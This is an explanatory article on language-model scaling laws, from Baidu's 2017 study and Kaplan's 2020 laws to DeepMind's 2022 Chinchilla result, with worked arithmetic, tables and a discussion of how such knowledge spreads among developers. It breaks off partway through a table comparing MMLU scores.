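# How scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer methods spread among AI developers

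## What a scaling law is, and what makes knowledge easy to copy

A scaling law, in artificial intelligence, is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size, its training data or the computing used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many small models and fitting a curve to their results. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, describes the purpose as extrapolation from models that are easy to train to one that is not. The main application is large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their largest training runs cost too much to repeat. Developers have published such formulas since 2020, and rivals have adopted them at different speeds. How fast this kind of knowledge spreads depends partly on what it consists of, a question that philosophers and economists studied long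 before large language models existed.

### Pretraining, tokens and loss

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters step by step so that the model predicts the text better. The unit of prediction is the token, often a word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early study from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its collection of web pages held about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens, which is roughly 1.4 tokens per word.

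At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss is the average of −ln p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be zero if the model always gave the right token a probability of one, and about 10.8 if it gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257. A loss of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, since ln 20 is about 3.

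Loss suits curve-fitting because there is no way to cheat on it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay on why training large models is hard, points out that a model can lower its loss only by predicting the actual next token with well-calibrated probabilities. The essay also warns that the loss describes one particular dataset. Much of the web is celebrity gossip and forum posts, so a model can get steadily better at predicting web text while improving very little at hard mathematics.

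### Counting the compute

Papers on scaling laws commonly use N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens, and C for the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). For standard models, C is about 6ND. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. A backward pass then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss. This takes about twice as many operations, 4N, because it needs derivatives for both the parameters and the intermediate values that pass between layers. The total is about 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

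Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 33 hours.

The formula omits the computation that relates each token to the others in its context. Kaplan and colleagues give the size of this missing term. For a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 (about 1.5 billion parameters) reading 1,024 tokens at a time, it adds about 5 percent to the computation in the forward pass. The omission would matter more with much longer contexts or much narrower models. Kaplan and colleagues also excluded from N the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens, because the trends were cleaner without them.

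The same compute budget can train quite different models. The 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations above could also train a model with 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with half a billion parameters on 40 billion. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares a larger model to a telescope with a wider aperture, and more data to a longer exposure. The compute-optimal choice is the pair of N and D that reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Finding it requires a formula for loss in both variables, which the Chinchilla study supplied in 2022.

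### A power law with a floor

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, for instance, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95 when nothing else was in short supply. Such a law cannot hold forever, since it would carry the loss all the way toward zero, and text is not fully predictable. Nobody can infer from the rest of the web which friend a blogger will mention next. Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws but acknowledged that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. A later paper by many of the same researchers, as the LessWrong post *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* recounts, divided the loss into a reducible part and an irreducible constant. With compute as the variable, the result is

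L = E + A/C^a

where E is the floor, A sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and the exponent a sets how quickly the remainder shrinks. Suppose E = 2, A = 1,000 and a = 0.15 (invented values, chosen because they give round results).

| Compute C | Loss L | Loss above the floor, L − 2 | Logarithm (base 10) of L − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.3 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
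| 10²² | 2.50 | 0.50 | −0.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.25 | 0.25 | −0.6 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the distance to the floor. The last column therefore falls by 0.3 each time, and the points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. Subtracting E and taking logarithms turns the formula into log(L − E) = log A − a log C, a line with slope −a. If E is not subtracted, the points lie on a curve. A developer who had only the first two runs and assumed a floor of zero would see the loss fall by a quarter, expect the same proportional drop with each further hundredfold increase, and forecast a loss of about 1.7 at 10²⁴ operations, which is below the floor of 2.

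The straight line makes the method useful because developers can fit it to small, cheap runs and extend it to predict the results of larger ones. The line is still a regularity in measurements. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) cautions that a scaling law may summarize what researchers observe without giving a complete causal mechanism. The fit does not guarantee that the trend continues beyond the last measured point.

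### Settings that allow no second try

Developers who fit a law of this kind assume that every training run behind it went reasonably well, which depends on hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training starts. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The batch size is the amount of text the model processes between adjustments. Weight decay steadily shrinks the parameters toward zero. In most of their runs, Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each and made 250,000 adjustments. The learning rate rose over the first 3,000 adjustments and then declined to zero.

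A developer can find good hyperparameters for a small model by trying many combinations. Ten learning rates and five batch sizes make 50 combinations. If each trial uses a thousandth of the final run's compute, the whole search adds 5 percent to the total. At full size, the same search would use as much compute as training the final model 50 times. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* calls such sweeps prohibitively expensive at scale and lists bad hyperparameters among ten ways to fail, because a poorly tuned model may still improve with size, but very inefficiently. The developer also can't simply reuse the best values from a small model, because under the usual way of setting up a network, the best learning rate shifts as the network gets wider. Developers therefore need a rule that predicts good settings for a large model from experiments on small ones, and others could copy such a rule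 just as they could copy the scaling laws for loss.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Whether a stranger can use such a rule after only reading it is part of an older problem. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the fact that people know things they cannot put into words. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and may even ride perfectly well with a mistaken theory of it. Polanyi's medical example is closer to engineering. Textbooks list the symptoms of diseases, but a student cannot use the list until she has practiced applying it at the bedside under a teacher.

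Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge could be partly described. Motion studies, he allowed, can identify some of the movements in a skill, but a person who has learned the separate movements still has to find the knack of combining them. Similarly, he thought that instructions succeed because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not put into words. In a later passage, quoted by Bartholomaei (2005) in *To Know is to Be*, Polanyi called formulae and graphs "strictly meaningless" without the tacit knowledge of the person who uses them. A scaling law is a formula, so on this view a reader must already know a great deal to use even the most compact published law.

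Economists have been less impressed by the idea of tacit knowledge. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to it. According to Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they were criticizing the habit of treating all unwritten knowledge as if it could not be written down. They distinguished knowledge that people have articulated, knowledge that people could articulate but have not, and knowledge that no one can articulate. The codebook, a shared dictionary that readers need to decode a text, is central to their scheme. A research group may know its codebook so well that no one opens it any more, which leads outside observers to conclude wrongly that the group's knowledge is tacit. The economists argued that whether people write down what they could depends on costs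 and benefits.

Drawing up a codebook takes much more work than passing on the finished text. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, broke codification into building a model, creating a language and writing messages. Scaling laws fit this description closely. The power law is the model, terms such as N, D, C and loss are the language, and the papers are the messages. A newcomer who has learned the language can read the next paper with almost no extra effort.

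Kimble takes an objection to the codebook idea from the scholar Paul Duguid. If a text needs a codebook, the codebook needs another to explain it, and the series ends only with a person who already knows what to do. The objection is sound, but it doesn't settle how much that person must already know, which is a factual question for each piece of knowledge. In what follows, knowledge counts as codified if a stranger with ordinary training in the field could use it from the text alone, and as tacit to the extent that using it also requires practice.

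### Form, coefficients and skill

A developer could copy the form of a rival's scaling law, its fitted coefficients, or the skill of running the experiments that produce them.

The form of a scaling law is the equation with its constants still written as letters. It fits on one line and is easy to copy. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the laws stay portable as the technology changes because "compute" in the formula is an abstraction that leaves out many details of how a particular system does the work. But the field has not settled on one equation. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, surveyed published work and found that the formula varies from study to study.

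The coefficients are the numbers that replace the letters E, A and a in the example above. They are as easy to write down as the form, but they are specific to a particular dataset and set-up. Kaplan and colleagues warned that several of their constants depended on the vocabulary and the method of dividing text into tokens, and so had no fundamental meaning. For example, if a model's total loss over a passage is 2,400 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), the loss per token is 2.4 when the passage is divided into 1,000 tokens and 3.0 when it is divided into 800, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. The choice of text matters too. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of a training corpus to measure how removing duplicates, filtering and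 rewriting the text alter scaling behavior. A developer with its own data therefore takes a risk by using someone else's coefficients. Fitting new ones is safer, but it requires experiments and people who can run them.

That skill is harder to acquire from a paper. Li and colleagues note that the training set-up and the numerical method of fitting can each change the resulting law, and that published studies disagree on questions as basic as the best number of tokens per parameter. Experienced teams can go wrong as well. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that one of the most widely used fitting methods gives biased answers even on artificial data with no noise. On published data from Meta's Llama 3, the bias made the estimate of the best model size too low, an error they equate to 6.5 percent of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

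Other errors appear only in large models. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes bugs that leak a little information about later tokens into the prediction. Small models train normally because they lack the capacity to exploit the leak, but when a model is large enough to exploit it, training collapses for no apparent reason. A developer could therefore fit a clean scaling law to the small runs and still have the large run fail.

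The essay's author presents it as an attempt to express tacit knowledge, which supports the economists' view that much of this know-how could be written down but hadn't been. Polanyi's gap remains, though, because an engineer who has been warned about subtle leaks still needs experience to find one in a large codebase.

Secrecy makes these ideas harder to test. A developer can record a scaling law's coefficients in one line of an internal document and never release them. The fit is fully codified, and a new employee could use it the same afternoon, but outsiders have to run their own experiments or do without, exactly as they would if the knowledge were tacit. So a law's slow spread is not enough by itself to tell whether the knowledge was hard to write down or its owner chose not to share it.

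## Kaplan's 2020 scaling laws and the models built on them

The first groups to measure scaling laws published their coefficients, so secrecy does not complicate this early history. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the earliest large study. It measured how error falls as training data grows in machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments took roughly 50 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

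### Baidu's forerunner

The group shuffled a large dataset and cut it into pieces, each about twice the size of the one before. For each piece, they searched for the model that made the fewest errors on a fixed set of unseen examples and plotted its error against the amount of data. In all four fields, the points followed a power law over a wide range. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. For models that predict the next word, the exponent was about 0.066, which means that doubling the data lowers the loss by 4.5 percent and halving the loss takes nearly 40,000 times as much data.

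Two quite different network designs gave almost the same exponent, which led Hestness and colleagues to suggest that a better design lowers the whole curve without making it steeper. They expected the curve to flatten at an irreducible error. They recommended several practical uses, such as comparing designs on small datasets and estimating the compute needed to reach a target accuracy. When their larger language models deviated from the trend, they took this as a sign that the batch size and learning rate needed retuning. Many of the ways developers now use scaling laws had therefore been published by December 2017.

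The Baidu group also measured how large the best model was for each amount of data, D. For most of their word models, size grew roughly as D^0.7, so about 20 times as much data called for a model eight times larger. The experiments did not address how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Two years later, Jonathan Rosenfeld and three co-authors came closer to that question in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), which fitted error as a joint function of model size and data.

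### The laws of January 2020

Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They first tested the effect of a network's shape and found that, with the parameter count N held fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. This made the laws much easier to use, since a developer needed only the parameter count and could ignore most of the design.

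They then fitted a separate power law for each of the three quantities. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Quantity that limits the model | Fitted loss | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 84% of its earlier value |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 80% |
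| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 89% |

The first two laws hold when no other factor limits performance. The third holds when the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data and uses small enough batches.

To find that best division, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss partway through training:

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

Here S is the number of parameter updates, corrected for batch size, and N_c and S_c are fitted constants. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited training. With a fixed compute budget, a larger N requires a smaller S. The second exponent is about ten times the first, so the second term shrinks much faster as S grows than the first does as N grows. Minimizing the sum therefore favors a very large model and a short training run.

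By this calculation, the best point to stop training is when the loss is about 10 percent above what the model would eventually reach. Researchers usually trained to within perhaps 2 percent of that final loss. The group estimated that a model with 2.7 times as many parameters, stopped at the earlier point, would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute.

### Ten times the compute

In the fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. The exponents add up to one because compute is proportional to N times D. For a developer with ten times the compute, the advice works out as

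- parameters: 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times as many
- tokens: 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times as many

and 5.4 × 1.9 is about 10. Nearly all the extra data goes into larger batches, which grow by a factor of 1.7. The number of adjustments rises by only 7 percent.

With the published constants, the optimal number of training tokens per parameter falls as the compute budget grows. At one petaflop/s-day, the optimal model has 1.3 billion parameters and is trained on 20 billion tokens, or about 15 tokens per parameter. At a thousand times that budget, it has about 200 billion parameters and is trained on about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 0.6 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

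This reversed the Baidu result, as the OpenAI group noted. The group estimated that a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data to avoid overfitting (learning the peculiarities of its training text), while the Baidu exponent implies 20 times as much. The two groups used different networks and asked somewhat different questions, so the numbers don't directly contradict each other. But a developer reading both papers in 2020 would have found published support both for increasing data faster than model size and for doing the reverse.

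The paper also lists its limitations. The group had no theory to explain the laws and said it might not have tuned some important hyperparameter. It recommended stopping training early but had not tried higher learning rates in runs that did so. The group also calculated where the laws had to fail. If data grows with compute only as C^0.27, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. This happens at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

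### GPT-3 and its successors

OpenAI acted on the result within four months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. It was more than 100 times the size of the largest model in the scaling study.

There is good evidence of a direct link between the scaling laws and GPT-3. In a caption, Brown and colleagues cite the scaling laws as the basis for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical." They illustrate this by comparing a GPT-3 version of about 3 billion parameters with RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model of 355 million. Both took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days to train, but OpenAI used that compute to train a larger model on less data. In the list of contributions, Brown and colleagues credit Kaplan and McCandlish with using scaling laws to guide decisions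 about model and data size. The GPT-3 models' final loss also stayed close to the predicted power law over two further orders of magnitude of compute.

However, this fast uptake reveals little about how methods spread through published papers, because all ten people who wrote the scaling paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. They had the raw data and the code, and they could consult each other. Only developers outside OpenAI could show how people would use the paper without that access.

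Three such developers built models of similar or greater size over the next two years. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released Jurassic-1 in 2021. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described Gopher that December in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG in 2021 and gave the details in January 2022 in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022). The token count below for Jurassic-1 comes from the later Chinchilla study.

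| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size from Kaplan's formula at the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 310 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 320 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 440 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 650 billion |

The last column applies the published constants to each model's compute, estimated as 6ND. It assumes training at the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns and at which a run uses twice the compute that enters the formula. The figures are long extrapolations from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a different assumption about batch size would raise them.

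### The rule or the example

The sizes of the four models in the table cannot by themselves show which developers followed Kaplan's formula. All four have far more parameters for their data than earlier practice would have suggested, but all four are also smaller than the formula's optimal size. GPT-3, whose builders knew the formula best, is only a little over half that size. This is weak evidence against the formula's influence, because Kaplan's group estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20 percent more compute. Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG fall inside that range, and the other two fall just below it.

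Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. A developer scaling up from GPT-3 with Kaplan's exponents would have increased the data by a factor of 2.7^0.27, to about 390 billion tokens, and chosen around 360 billion parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia instead used three times as many parameters as OpenAI and slightly less data. DeepMind used 1.6 times GPT-3's compute, for which the same calculation gives about 340 billion tokens, but it kept to 300 billion. In both cases, essentially all the additional compute went into model size, which is more extreme than the published rule. This is what one would expect if developers held GPT-3's token count fixed and built the largest model they could.

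A shortage of text doesn't explain the constant figure, at least at DeepMind, which had collected about 2.35 trillion tokens and used 300 billion of them, or 12.8 percent, for Gopher. The same number of tokens also tends to cover more text when the vocabulary is larger, and vocabulary sizes differed between the models. Rae and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smaller than GPT-3's, and they note that Jurassic-1 had a larger one. Calculating the best amount of data separately for each model would be unlikely to produce the same round number.

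Rae and colleagues cite the scaling laws as background and describe GPT-3 as their confirmation in practice. But where they set out their training method, they say only that all their models received 300 billion tokens. The models ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, so the smallest had nearly 7,000 tokens per parameter, which was an inefficient use of compute. Brown and colleagues had also used 300 billion tokens for all eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters up. DeepMind may have kept the token count constant to isolate the effect of size, or matched GPT-3's count to make the comparison with GPT-3 cleaner.

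Smith and colleagues say they chose their model's size because larger models had already shown improvements, and that their work "continues the trend of large-scale language modeling," which they illustrate with a chart of model sizes over time. Their hyperparameters are an even clearer sign of imitation. To choose a learning rate, they plotted the rates that OpenAI had published for the GPT-3 models against model size and extended the curve to 530 billion parameters. Several other settings match GPT-3's exactly, including the weight decay of 0.1 and the decline of the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. Kaplan's paper included a formula for the learning rate, but it was unusable at this size. Kaplan and colleagues warned that it broke down above 10 billion parameters, and with a natural logarithm it reaches zero at about 12 billion and turns negative beyond that.

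Models were also growing before GPT-3. Brown and colleagues list earlier ones with 1.5, 8, 11 and finally 17 billion parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia had a further motive to build a record-sized model, since it was a good way to demonstrate their software for dividing one model among hundreds of processors. Much of their paper describes that software. Developers would probably have built larger models without the scaling laws, although perhaps they would have trained them on more data.

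Imitation and the scaling laws partly overlap as explanations, however. OpenAI had the laws when it chose GPT-3's proportions, so anyone who copied GPT-3 also adopted some of Kaplan's advice without needing to use the formula. The paper probably shaped GPT-3 directly and later models mainly through GPT-3's example. Rival developers seem to have made almost no use of the coefficients, but they did adopt the conclusion that size matters most, along with a token count and a table of learning rates.

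### An error in print

Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data was wrong. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. By that rule, all four models were much too large for the compute used to train them. Because Kaplan's rule was written down, developers could easily repeat it without checking it, which would have required a new series of training runs at different model sizes and durations.

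Published ideas also spread unevenly. Theorists picked up the general idea quickly. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), a mathematical treatment of why such curves arise, appeared 13 months after Kaplan's paper and named Baidu and OpenAI as the leading sources of measurements. It noted that some people had come to believe that power laws might be universal. Baidu's finding that data should grow faster than the model had been in print longer than OpenAI's advice, but it had no visible effect on the four models. The OpenAI group's warnings about untested learning rates and about the eventual failure of its own laws had no obvious effect on them either. Megatron-Turing NLG's estimated compute was close to the budget at which the group had expected its laws to contradict each other.

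These models performed well, which made the mistake in their design harder to notice. Gopher beat the best previous language models on about 81 percent of the tasks that Rae and colleagues could compare, and Smith and colleagues reported new records for Megatron-Turing NLG on several tests. A model that is too large for its training data still improves when its developer uses more compute, so developers couldn't tell from its scores how much better a smaller model with more data would have been until someone trained one.

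## Chinchilla: how the 2022 result was obtained

In March 2022, a few months after DeepMind described Gopher, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the company reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the leading language models were far too large for the compute used to train them. They concluded that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Most of the group had also worked on Gopher, so they were correcting their own laboratory's practice. They tested their conclusion by training a model named Chinchilla, and researchers now use that name for the result as well.

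The group trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens of text from the dataset DeepMind had built for Gopher. It then used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). The methods share much of their data, so they aren't independent experiments, but they rely on different assumptions.

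### A schedule for every run

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's error came partly from the learning rate. Developers usually start a run with a high learning rate and lower it along a curve shaped like half a cosine wave. The model reaches its best loss only once the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, which lasted 250,000 training steps, or about 130 billion tokens. They estimated the loss of a 30-billion-token run from a point partway through the longer run, when the learning rate was still almost 90 percent of its peak. A run planned to end at 30 billion tokens would have finished with a low learning rate and a better loss.

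This made short runs look worse than they were. At small budgets, the error made large models look worse, because they process few tokens for a given amount of compute, and favored small models trained for longer. The error shrank at larger budgets, where the best runs came closer to the full 130 billion tokens. The best model size therefore seemed to grow faster with compute than it did.

To avoid the problem, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a separate model for each training length and lowered the learning rate tenfold over that length. In a side experiment, a learning-rate schedule more than 25 percent longer than the training run clearly raised the final loss.

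Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models, most with more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. Size mattered because the plot of lowest loss against compute bends slightly on logarithmic axes, so very small models give a different forecast from larger ones. Hoffmann's group also included the vocabulary parameters that Kaplan's group had left out of N, although these make up only a small share of a large model.

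### Fixed sizes, varied token counts

For the training-curve method, the group took models from 70 million to about 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times. The longest of the four runs used 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. The analysis had four steps:

1. Smooth each run's loss curve and plot it against the compute used so far.
2. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, find the run with the lowest loss.
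3. Record that run's parameter count and the number of tokens it had processed.
4. Fit one power law to the recorded sizes and another to the recorded token counts.

At low compute, a small model has the lowest loss because it has already processed many tokens. As compute increases, progressively larger models overtake it. The best model size N and number of training tokens D both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as many tokens. Kaplan's exponents give a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens.

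This method uses losses from the middle of runs, so it could have repeated Kaplan's error. The group checked and found that every point the method selected fell in the last 15 percent of its run, when the learning rate had nearly finished falling.

### Curves at equal compute

The equal-compute method uses only final losses. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each, with fewer tokens for larger models.

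For each compute budget, the group plotted final loss against model size. The points form a valley because models on the left are too small to make good use of their data, while models on the right are too large to be trained on enough data within the budget. The group fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size, which was roughly 230 million parameters at the smallest budget. They called these curves IsoFLOP profiles, after FLOPs, short for floating-point operations.

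Power laws fitted to the nine lowest points had parameters growing as C^0.49 and tokens as C^0.51. When the group repeated the analysis on C4, a public set of web pages, both exponents were 0.50. On code from GitHub, they were 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 for tokens.

*Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023), an explanatory essay on the paper, points out that these estimates are not very precise. The main fit has only nine points, and those for C4 and GitHub have four each. Gopher's budget is nearly 200 times larger than the biggest budget in the experiment. To measure the uncertainty, Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the law 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the data. The middle 80 percent of the resulting exponents for model size ran from 0.46 to 0.53. With the line fixed at the largest experimental budget, these exponents give a best size of about 55 to 80 billion parameters at Gopher's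 budget, far below Gopher's 280 billion.

### A formula for the loss

For the parametric fit, the group assumed that the final loss depends on size and data in a particular way:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the floor. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The formula is the power law with a floor, extended from one variable to two.

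The group fitted the five constants to the final losses from the other two experiments. They compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and used a measure of error called the Huber loss, which gives outliers less weight than squared error does. Since a fitting program can settle on a poor solution, they started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of initial values and kept the best result:

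L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Theoretical results for simpler cases suggested exponents of about 0.5. Both fitted exponents are lower, so the loss falls more slowly than the theory would predict.

### Deriving the best N and D

The formula turns the choice of model size into a problem in calculus. The developer wants the lowest L for a fixed budget C = 6ND. Since D = C/(6N), the loss depends on N alone:

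L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term, but it leaves fewer tokens for training and so increases the third. At the minimum, the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives the best size, and the best number of tokens follows from the budget:

N = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

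D = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), or about 1.34 with the published constants.

The exponent for model size has β, the data exponent, in its numerator. If β is small, extra data reduces the loss only slowly, so the developer needs much more of it and has less compute left for parameters. Size and data grow at exactly the same rate only if α and β are equal. The corresponding exponents in Kaplan's formula were far apart, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that α and β were close, and reported that the best N grows as C^0.46 and the best D as C^0.54.

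The formula also shows what was wrong with Gopher. The table breaks down the predicted loss for three models trained with roughly the same compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, with E = 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
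| Optimum from the published constants | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 0.109 | 0.132 | 1.931 |

More than four-fifths of Gopher's avoidable loss came from a shortage of data. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. If the formula is right, developers who used only 300 billion tokens could not have matched Chinchilla by adding parameters.

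The loss curve is also very flat near its minimum. A model with 70 billion parameters is more than twice the optimal size in the last row, yet its predicted loss is only 0.006 higher. A developer can therefore miss the best size by a factor of two with little increase in loss, and finding that size by experiment requires very precise measurements.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

The methods agree fairly well on the exponents but less well on the best model for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations.

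| Method | Best N grows as | Best D grows as | Best size at Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 67 billion |
| Equal compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 63 billion |
| Parametric fit | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 40 billion |

The published constants for the parametric fit give the 32 billion parameters calculated above, but the group reported 40 billion. The figures most likely differ because the published exponents are rounded, and a small change in an exponent has a large effect when compute is close to 10²⁴ FLOPs.

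Hoffmann and colleagues explained why the parametric fit gives smaller optimal model sizes. The formula fitted the lowest-compute runs poorly, and the Huber loss treated them as outliers, so the result depended mostly on the higher-compute runs. Because the data curve slightly, relying on those runs lowers the estimate of the optimal model size.

The paper also has tables of the compute and tokens each method recommends for models from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters. Dividing tokens by parameters gives the ratio that developers later adopted as a rule of thumb.

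| Model size | Tokens per parameter, training curves | Equal compute | Parametric fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 175 billion | 21 | 25 | 69 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

A constant ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter therefore describes the results of the training-curve method well and those of the equal-compute method fairly well. It describes the parametric fit poorly, because the optimal ratio under that fit rises with model size.

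With D = 20N, the compute is C = 6N × 20N = 120N², so the best size is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's budget:

- parameters: √(5.76 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁰, or about 69 billion
- tokens: 20 × 69 billion ≈ 1.4 trillion

The compute needed to train a compute-optimal model grows with the square of its size, so doubling the parameters takes four times the compute. According to the training-curve method, a trillion-parameter model would be compute-optimal only with more than 200 times the compute used to train Gopher.

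In a summary on DeepMind's website dated April 12, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) applied their results to PaLM, a new Google model with 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens. They acknowledged that PaLM, which used about five times as much compute as Chinchilla, outperformed it on a range of tasks. But they estimated that the best model for PaLM's compute budget would have had 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. The square-root rule gives nearly the same figures, 144 billion and 2.9 trillion.

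### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues first tested their predictions against Kaplan's on a small scale. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the best model size was 4.68 billion parameters according to Kaplan's analysis and 2.86 billion according to their own. They trained a model close to each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

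For the large test, which used the same compute budget as Gopher, the group's estimates of the best size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. They chose 70 billion, citing the dataset and computational efficiency. A smaller model would have been difficult to train because it needed more text. One with 40 billion parameters would have needed 2.4 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 2.35 trillion that DeepMind had collected for Gopher. Even with 1.4 trillion tokens, Chinchilla went through the Wikipedia portion of the dataset 3.4 times and the largest set of web pages 1.24 times.

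Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on nearly five times as much data. The main comparison was on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to college physics.

| | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 60.0% |
| Forecasters' prediction for the best model in June 2023 | 63.4% |
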